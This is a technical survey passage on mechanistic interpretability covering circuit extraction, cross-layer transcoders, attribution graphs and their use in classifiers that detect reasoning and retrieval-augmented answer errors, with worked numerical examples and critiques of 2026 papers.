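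Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, use a GNN on much larger models, but their evidence is weaker. Their method, HAGD, groups learned features into clusters and uses GNN scores to choose which clusters to search in more detail. Removing the GNN lowers the share of the model's accuracy that the circuit preserves from 0.91 to 0.88 on modular arithmetic and from 0.85 to 0.82 on question answering. Because they removed the whole GNN, this comparison does not show what the graph's edges contribute. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that the GNN needs labels from exhaustive searches of small models or from human experts, that their validation is partly circular because it relies on ablation, and that they leave out attention circuits. They also leave confidence intervals across runs to future work, so the 0.03 differences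 may only reflect variation between runs.

### Learning to remove edges

*MechRL* needs no circuit labels. It trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, to remove edges from GPT-2 small. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all outgoing edges from one component, or stop. After each removal, GPT-2 runs with the removed edges patched, which gives a new faithfulness score f. This score is 1 if the circuit's next-token probabilities match the full model's, and 0 if they are as far off as when every edge is patched.

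The reward for a step is the change in

(1 − n/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where n is the number of remaining edges and τ is the target faithfulness. Cutting 30 edges adds 0.01 to the first term. If f is exactly at the target, losing more than 0.002 of faithfulness cancels this gain. The policy therefore learns to remove as many edges as it can while staying near the target.

EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring edges for each behaviour, and the policy is given only these edges to choose from. The study left out one well-known behaviour, repeating an earlier pattern in the text, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

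Training covered twelve behaviours, which were four variations each of IOI, comparing years and completing Python documentation. The trained policy then worked on seven new behaviours, without further training or after 80 more rounds of training on the new behaviour. For five of them, the results were:

| New behaviour | No further training: faithfulness, edges | Further training: faithfulness, edges | ACDC: faithfulness, edges |
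|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 0.997, 628 | 0.995, 390 | 0.94, 67 |
| Simple syllogisms | 0.826, 1,175 | 0.920, 290 | 0.93, 108 |
| Opposite syllogisms | 0.847, 779 | 0.943, 700 | 0.92, 155 |
| Capitals of countries | 0.843, 753 | 0.892, 650 | 0.72, 113 |
| Multiple choice | 0.874, 819 | 0.933, 700 | 0.94, 217 |

On the other two behaviours, subject-verb agreement and acronyms, the policy's circuits had 480 and 491 edges before further training. For the six behaviours whose circuits researchers had already studied, the policy recovered most or all of the known components, including all seven for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

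Circuit size is better evidence that the policy transfers than high faithfulness, which is weak evidence because the 3,000 edges from EAP-IG are already 92% to 100% faithful on these behaviours. Even with more than twice as many training rounds, policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those of the pretrained policy after its further training. The policy also does more than copy the EAP-IG ranking, since its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges on nine of ten behaviours.

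Even with transfer, the search takes a lot of computation. Without further training, the policy makes about 17 attempts at each behaviour and keeps the most faithful circuit, which takes around 2,500 runs of GPT-2. Further training adds about 40,000 runs. By comparison, ACDC took between 3,400 and 20,000 runs and usually found much smaller circuits. Training the original policy took about 600,000 runs.

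Avoiding labels does not solve the problem of OR gates either. The policy rescores the remaining edges after every cut, so it can learn not to remove both edges of an OR gate. But in the example with y = min(1, h1 + h2), removing either edge alone leaves faithfulness unchanged and makes the circuit smaller, so the reward favors removing one of the two, as ACDC does.

The policy network processes each edge separately, then combines the average and maximum over all edges into a shared summary. It doesn't pass messages along the graph, so it is not a GNN. Its results therefore show that a search procedure can transfer between behaviours, but not that the graph's connections help it transfer.

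These behaviours all come from one model, so the experiment does not test transfer to other models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tests such transfer by learning to translate a small model's circuit scores into scores for a larger one. It trains the translation on the faithfulness of the resulting circuit, so it doesn't need labels for the larger model. The method worked best when translating from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 to the 3-billion-parameter one, and less well for larger differences in size and for Qwen-2.5.

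## Attribution graphs built from learned features

A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers can show that an MLP layer matters for an answer, but not what the layer contributes. Attribution graphs have smaller nodes, most of them learned features, and their edges estimate how strongly one node influences another on a single prompt.

### Why neurons make poor nodes

Neurons would also be smaller nodes, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so an edge from one could mean any of several things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, two features in one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a network stores features A and B as a single number, h = A − B. If only A is active, ReLU(h) recovers its value, and if only B is active,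 ReLU(−h) does. If both equal 1, h is 0 and the network loses both. This rarely matters when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together, but h on its own still responds to both.

Neurons can also mix features when there are enough dimensions for every feature. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a feature along either one changes both neurons.

Learned features are easier to describe than neurons. In a common test, a language model writes a description of when a feature is active, and a second step measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) note that features do much better on this test than neurons, even when the comparison includes only the most active neurons in a layer. But as Shi and colleagues point out,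 a good description doesn't prove that the network uses the feature.

### Transcoders

A transcoder finds features by learning to imitate an MLP layer. For one token, let x be the layer's input and y its output. The version that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes

- a = f( W_enc · x + b_enc )
- ŷ = W_dec · a + b_dec

where ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of y and each entry of a is the activation of one feature. Every feature has an encoder vector in W_enc, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector in W_dec, which determines what it adds to the output. The function f is often JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A transcoder has many more features than x has coordinates, but training keeps most of them at 0 for any given token.

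Sparse autoencoders also learn sparse features, but they reconstruct the same activations they take as input, and they describe what a network represents at one point. A transcoder can replace a layer because it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input.

With a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature can also write to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

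ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over the layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖d(i)‖ · a(i) )

The first sum runs over the layers and measures the reconstruction error. The second runs over the features, where d(i) is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined into one vector. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of this penalty.

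The cross-layer design shortens graphs. If several layers strengthen the same concept, per-layer transcoders need a feature for it in each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 in length with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

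A CLT is much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders. For a model with 36 layers, it needs 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. Training one is still feasible for small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

Layers also differ in how many features they need. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. When they allowed ten active features per layer, the CLT left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Their method instead ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. It gave about 14 of these to layer 16 and only one to the last layer. On average, it left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that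 used 452 features per token.

### From a transcoder to a graph

The first step is to build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer and leaving attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer model, using a CLT with 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. The two models differ partly because errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the errors accumulate.

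The second step removes this mismatch for one prompt. At each layer and token, an error node stores the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. If the true output is (5, 2) and the estimate is (4, 2.5), the error node holds (1, −0.5). Adding these fixed vectors back makes every activation and the final output exactly match those of the original model.

The third step freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token, and the numbers by which the normalisation layers divide. Both keep the values they had on this prompt. Everything between two features is now linear, apart from paths through other features, which the graph represents as separate edges.

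The fourth step computes the edges. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = dec(s)ᵀ · J · enc(t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, dec(s) is its decoder vector, and enc(t) is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries a signal from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. For a CLT, w is the sum of one such term for each layer the source writes to before the target reads. A single backward pass from the target gives the edges from all its sources.

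In a made-up example, a model whose residual stream has two coordinates processes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 3). A "say Austin" feature at the token "is" has encoder vector (2, 2). One attention head connects the two tokens.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Decoder vector of "Texas" | (1, 3) |
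| The head's value and output matrices swap the coordinates | (3, 1) |
| Multiply by the frozen attention weight, 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Divide by the frozen normalisation value, 2 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Take the dot product with the encoder vector (2, 2) | w = 2 |
| Multiply by the activation, 3 | edge = 6 |

Without bias terms, the edges into a feature add up to the total input to its activation function. Suppose "Texas" contributes 6 to "say Austin", the token "is" contributes 3, and an error node contributes 1, for a total of 10. If the feature's threshold is 5, removing "Texas" would lower the total to 4 and switch "say Austin" off. This is a prediction about the frozen model, and testing it requires intervening on the original model.

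### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. The resulting shares measure how much of a node's input comes from each source. Here is the rest of the Dallas example, with made-up numbers for the remaining edges:

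| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| token "Dallas" → "Texas" | 4 | 0.8 |
| error node → "Texas" | −1 | 0.2 |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 6 | 0.6 |
| token "is" → "say Austin" | 3 | 0.3 |
| error node → "say Austin" | 1 | 0.1 |
| "say Austin" → logit for "Austin" | 8 | 0.8 |
| error node → logit for "Austin" | 2 | 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the logit. "Texas" has only one such path, so its influence is 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48. If the matrix S holds all the shares, the sum S + S² + S³ + …, which equals (I − S)⁻¹ − I, gives every influence at once.

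Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence. The default setting typically removes about nine in ten nodes.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. In the example, it is 0.8 · 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.624, and the other 0.376 starts at error nodes.

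The completeness score gives partial credit. For each feature and for the output, it takes the share of direct input that does not come from error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself counting as 1:

(1 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.48 · 0.8) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.48) = 0.835

Replacement scores are usually lower because errors compound along a path. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt.

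| Source | Transcoder and model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Cross-Layer TopK, Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | JumpReLU CLT, same model | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | CLT with ten features per layer, same model | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | JumpReLU CLT, 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | per-layer transcoders, same model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
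| Draye and colleagues | JumpReLU CLT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, averaged over 100 prompts after leaving out those with trivial answers. In their comparison, the JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which creates more paths for influence. The scores also don't measure whether anyone can understand the features or whether the original model works the same way.

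Everything pruned from a graph counts as error. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three features into one supernode.

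Grouping is often necessary because transcoders tend to split concepts too finely. For example, no single feature was active on all of a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". The features were grouped by hand after automatic clustering failed to produce all the groups needed. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher takes about two hours to read one graph.

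Language models can now do much of this work. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of the features and has it sort the features into supernodes. On 100 two-hop questions about capitals, where the answer depends on an intermediate fact, it produced a supernode for that fact in 97 cases. Its groups were as interpretable as human ones on automated tests. But because the pipeline works from descriptions, a group labelled "Texas" shows only that the graph contains features with such descriptions, not that the original model needs them.

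Birardi and Paulo instead use fixed rules based on how each feature behaves on four or five related prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is" and could have been a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it was active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

This method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human grouping of the same graph scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features, and including more features almost automatically raises both scores.

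A swap test gives a fairer comparison. For each of the 49 other US states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for that state's city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding ones for Dallas, Texas or Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with features from the automatic grouping and for 38 with features from the human one. Random features from the same layers never produced this change. In larger tests of the automatic grouping, the success rate ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters. These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and they also searched for an effective amplification strength.

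### What error nodes and frozen attention hide

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there, which can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

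Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph also leaves out why a head attends to a particular token, and includes only what the head copies from that token to another. For example, a model may have to predict the word after "Aunt" in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally". Earlier research on small transformers found that certain heads attend to the token that followed a previous occurrence of the current one, which here is "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but does not represent the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

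The problem is clearer in multiple-choice questions. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B but omitted the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further manual analysis found three features that mark correct options, and interventions confirmed that they were important, though how they attract attention is still partly a guess.

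The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what switched these features off.

In principle, one can also trace attention with features. The attention score multiplies a query from one token by a key from another, and both are sums of contributions from features. Suppose features with activations 2 and 1 contribute to the query, and a feature with activation 3 contributes to the key. The score then contains the terms 2 · 3 · u and 1 · 3 · v, where u and v are fixed numbers that depend on the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 features on each side, however, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. Several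 heads may also produce an effect together, so a single head's terms could be misleading. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their software and list this kind of tracing as an important next step.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A CLT feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of near-copies of one concept, as with Copenhagen. It might also replace a chain of different steps. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training encourages this second kind of replacement.

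They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that two inputs differ. The first layer computes

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i = 1. For (1, 1, 1, −1), only g is 1, so i = 0.

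The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, with eight working features in the first layer and no active features in the second. Four of the eight each activated for one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h. Per-layer transcoders did learn this dependence, because their second-layer features had to use the first layer's output.

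Training favors the shortcut because extra decoder vectors add little to the penalty. The penalty uses the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one, so four vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would have a total of 4. Methods that limit the number of active features count a feature once, no matter how many layers it writes to.

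The evidence from real language models is less direct. On GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. When they used a CLT on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders the contributions were spread evenly across layers. However, the two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, and a CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also shift contributions towards early layers. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, by contrast, the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36.

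In one case, the two methods gave different explanations. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues think the CLT missed a real step, but acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders might have added a step that the model doesn't perform.

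One reader of the work argued that a single layer could compute the XOR function correctly, so it might not matter that the CLT uses one. Georg Lange replied that a transcoder should reveal how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. The same reader also thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Another reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, where the shortcut might give wrong answers. Lange liked the idea but added that two different mechanisms can also agree on new inputs.

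Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount. They had not tried this, but a reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. Ameisen and colleagues recognise the risk themselves. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, a loop that the CLT graph does not show. They note that if the loop exists in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful there.

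### Hidden states as nodes

An attribution graph can be built without transcoders by making each node the whole residual stream at one layer and token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build such graphs in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study wrong answers. They start from the difference in logits between the wrong token and a better alternative, then use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide it backwards among the hidden states of each earlier layer. If the wrong token's logit is 4 higher, one hidden state might receive 3 and another 1, and the method then divides these amounts among the states before them.

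The method needs no extra training for each model and can handle long prompts. In one benchmark used by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, prompts averaged about 12,400 tokens. But a node contains everything the model represents at that point, so a strong edge does not identify which information mattered. They also needed cases where replacing a single token would have put the model back on the right path, which were only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Even among these, the results were informative only in some cases.

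### Pieces of the weights as nodes

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take their nodes from the weights. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U(c) · V(c)ᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V(c), and writes to one direction, U(c). A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in many ways, and VPD searches for a split in which any given input needs only a few of them.

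The small network from the first section shows why the choice matters. Its first layer computes (2·x1 − x2, x1 + x2) before the ReLUs. One split has a subcomponent for each hidden neuron. For the input (1, 3), the first neuron is inactive, so removing its subcomponent leaves the output at −4. Another split has a subcomponent for each input variable. Removing the one for x1 changes the output to −3, and removing the one for x2 changes it to 5, so both are necessary. By this standard, the first split is better for this input.

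VPD trains a second network to estimate which subcomponents each token needs. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. Training therefore includes an adversary that searches for the most harmful combination of removals. The adversary is meant to rule out decompositions in which two parts seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged.

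The method has worked on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. On average, each token required 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use. The method is not fully robust, since a longer search by the adversary still found removals that completely changed the output. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same prediction loss, but this advantage disappeared when all methods were trained on the same objective.

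VPD can also split attention layers, which helps with frozen attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" that interacts mainly with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other mostly to "there" and "here". Together they direct attention from the verb back to the start of phrases like "it is" and "there are", mostly through one head but partly through another.

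They also built attribution graphs from these subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. One pruning method, run without the adversary, produced a graph of six subcomponents with two short paths. One path carried information about gender from "princess", and the other responded to the verb "lost". Keeping only these six subcomponents raised the probability to 0.895. With the adversary, the graph had 150 subcomponents. The two short paths were still among the strongest, but the smaller graph had left out many other parts that affect the prediction.

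### Influence graphs and executable graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a good attribution graph is an incomplete explanation, because nobody can use it to compute the model's output without the model itself. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them. They apply this criticism to their own graphs too.

In the small network's attribution graph for the input (2, 1), the edges to y are 9 from h1 and −3 from h2, which add up to the output of 6. For (1, 3), the contributions are 0 and −4. The first graph doesn't show that h1 switches off for (1, 3), because it leaves out the ReLU. The formulas from the first section include the ReLU, so one can run them on any input.

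Influence can also be misleading on the original prompt. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its input barely affects the attention pattern, so a gradient-based method will underestimate the effect of removing that input.

The models behind a transcoder graph can be run, but with limits. The corrected model for one prompt keeps the features' thresholds, so researchers can change a feature and recompute the rest, but its attention patterns and error nodes still come from the original run. The replacement model without these corrections works on any prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues' version matched the original model's next token only half the time. A classifier that detects signs of a wrong answer in an attribution graph does not need to recompute the answer, so a record of influence may be enough.

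## Predicting errors from attribution graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier to find mistakes in a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds one attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes. It reduces each graph to a list of statistics and gives them to gradient-boosted trees rather than a GNN. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

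The graphs use per-layer transcoders and start from the last token of the step. The statistics fall into three families. The last column of the table gives the classifier's AUROC on arithmetic problems when each family is left out. With all three families, the AUROC is 0.925.

| Family | Examples | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Global statistics | number of active features, number of nodes after pruning, probability of the likeliest next token | 0.896 |
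| Node statistics | average and maximum activation, average influence, number of active features in each layer | 0.883 |
| Topological statistics | number of edges, density, length of the shortest path from a prompt token to the output | 0.909 |

### Finding rare mistakes

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For the expressions, they kept a step only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They also dropped every step after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be valid in itself and still build on a wrong number.

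| Dataset | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three datasets, but wrong steps are so rare that, even at its best score, most of the steps it flags would be correct. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. A threshold that catches 114 of them also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps contain a mistake. The Boolean dataset has about 250 wrong steps, and Zhao and colleagues tested on a fifth of it, so the Boolean result depends on only about 50 wrong steps.

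The baselines were not very strong. The best one for arithmetic and GSM8K was the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number and needs no training, whereas CRV learns from thousands of labelled steps. The only other methods that learned from labels were two probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations averaged over the step. They scored between 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. On two of the three datasets, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. The 31 further layers probably add something useful, so better-trained probes might close part of the gap.

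The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy score. After training on Boolean expressions, it scored 0.444 on GSM8K, which means it ranked correct steps as slightly more suspicious than wrong ones. A classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but scored 0.652 on Boolean expressions, compared with 0.759 for the specialised one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error differ between tasks. Another possibility is that the classifier partly learns properties of each dataset that have little to do with reasoning, such as the typical length of its problems.

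### Graph size and other shortcuts

Longer texts produce larger graphs, and length can predict mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten, and longer expressions also had a larger share of wrong steps. A classifier could therefore score above 0.5 just by giving larger graphs a higher probability of error.

At least one of CRV's statistics, the total number of active features, is close to a count of tokens. The transcoders keep at most 128 active features per layer and token, and the model has 32 layers, so each token can add at most 4,096 active features. If most of these slots are filled, a text of 100 tokens has around 400,000 active features and a text of 200 tokens around 800,000, whatever the model is doing. Zhao and colleagues single out this total as one of five statistics that are highly predictive on GSM8K.

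Length cannot fully explain CRV's results, because CRV kept its lead over the baselines when Zhao and colleagues tested arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operators separately. But within each group, the text still grows from one step to the next. A classifier given only the token count and step number would show how much these contribute, but the paper does not include one.

There is also no control that leaves out all information from the graph. Dropping the topological statistics lowers the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, which suggests that the shape of the graph matters little, but the remaining node statistics still include influence scores, which depend on the edges. A proper control would use only measurements that don't require edges: the activations, the number of active features in each layer and the model's output probabilities.

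The node statistics also include the influence of error nodes. Transcoders work badly on unusual text, so if wrong steps tend to contain unusual text, the classifier could be detecting the transcoder's failures instead of the model's.

The timing of the graph matters too. At the last token of a step, the model has already written the wrong number. The graph describes how it predicts what comes next, which is a different computation from the one that produced the mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last token gathers the evidence of a faulty calculation. They also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the new one:

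| Dataset | AUROC before the step | AUROC after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.687 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.702 |

Most of the signal is therefore present before the mistake. The model may already have selected the wrong operation, or the graph may only reflect the problem's difficulty.

Building a graph for every step takes far more computation than the baselines need, and Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool rather than a practical checker. Size limits are common in this area of research. CRV keeps at most 4,096 feature nodes per graph. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to assess whether code written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 is correct. It keeps up to 8,192 feature nodes per graph but skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

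### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to look for features that cause mistakes. On the problem 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged this step. In the step's graph, a last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result" and reached the right answer, 147.

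In the other problem, −(5 + (4 * 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model instead multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

These cases show that single features can change which operation the model performs next, but they are weaker evidence about why the model went wrong. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the logits, since there are no later layers for it to influence. Setting it to zero may only have lowered the score of "Multiply" below that of "Add", and forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well. The cause of the premature multiplication could lie much earlier in the network.

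The success rate is also unknown, because Zhao and colleagues report two successes but not how many mistakes they tried to correct. Nor do they report whether random features would have had the same effect, or how often the same change would spoil a correct step. Switching off multiplication would presumably hurt when multiplying is correct. Neither case tests the statistics that the classifier relies on, so even if a multiplication feature matters, a denser graph or a higher average influence may not lead to mistakes.

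### Graphs of answers from retrieved text

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search a collection of documents and add the best passages to the prompt. A model can still answer wrongly when those passages contain the answer, and Guo and colleagues train a GNN to detect these errors from the model's attribution graph.

Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from three datasets that require combining facts from several passages, and another language model judged the answers. Each graph was built by computing attributions between transcoder features and then adding them up by token. The edge from "Torch" to "1942", for instance, would hold the total influence of all features at the first token on all features at the second. Adding up the attributions makes the graph much smaller but removes the individual features.

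They compared correct and wrong answers on six statistics. The table also gives each statistic's value for the six-edge graph of the small network from the first section.

| Statistic | Small network | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path along the arrows | 2 edges | longer |
| Average number of edges per node, incoming plus outgoing | 2.4 | higher |
| Density: edges divided by all possible directed edges | 6/20 = 0.3 | higher |
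| Share of node triples with no edge between them | 1/10 | lower |
| Share of triples in which two nodes point to the third | 3/10 | higher |
| Highest PageRank, a score that is high for nodes on which many paths converge | 0.42, at y | lower |

Guo and colleagues suggest this is because correct answers come from deep processing that draws on many tokens, while wrong ones come from shallow processing that depends on a few. They found a similar pattern in Qwen-3 8B.

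The GNN takes these six statistics and the graph as input. Each node has a type (question, retrieved text, answer or intermediate), its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, and its PageRank. Each edge has the value tanh(w), where w is its weight. This keeps edge values between −1 and 1 but makes large weights hard to tell apart, since weights of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999. The input includes no text or feature descriptions.

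The GNN is a two-layer graph transformer. In each layer, nodes first exchange messages along the edges. Every node then attends to all the others, so information can also travel between nodes that don't share an edge. The readout combines the average, sum and maximum of the final node states with the six statistics, and a small network turns the result into a probability that the answer is correct.

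For each dataset, Guo and colleagues used 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, half for training and validation and half for testing. This balance makes accuracy easy to interpret, since a detector that always gave the same verdict would be 50% accurate. But if the model being checked were usually right, the detector would raise many more false alarms for each real error.

### What the comparison leaves out

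The only baseline is the model's own assessment. After the model answers, it is asked whether its answer is correct, and the more probable of "Yes" and "No" is taken as its response. The GNN was 11.53% more accurate on average. The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points, and elsewhere it describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement, which is a relative figure.

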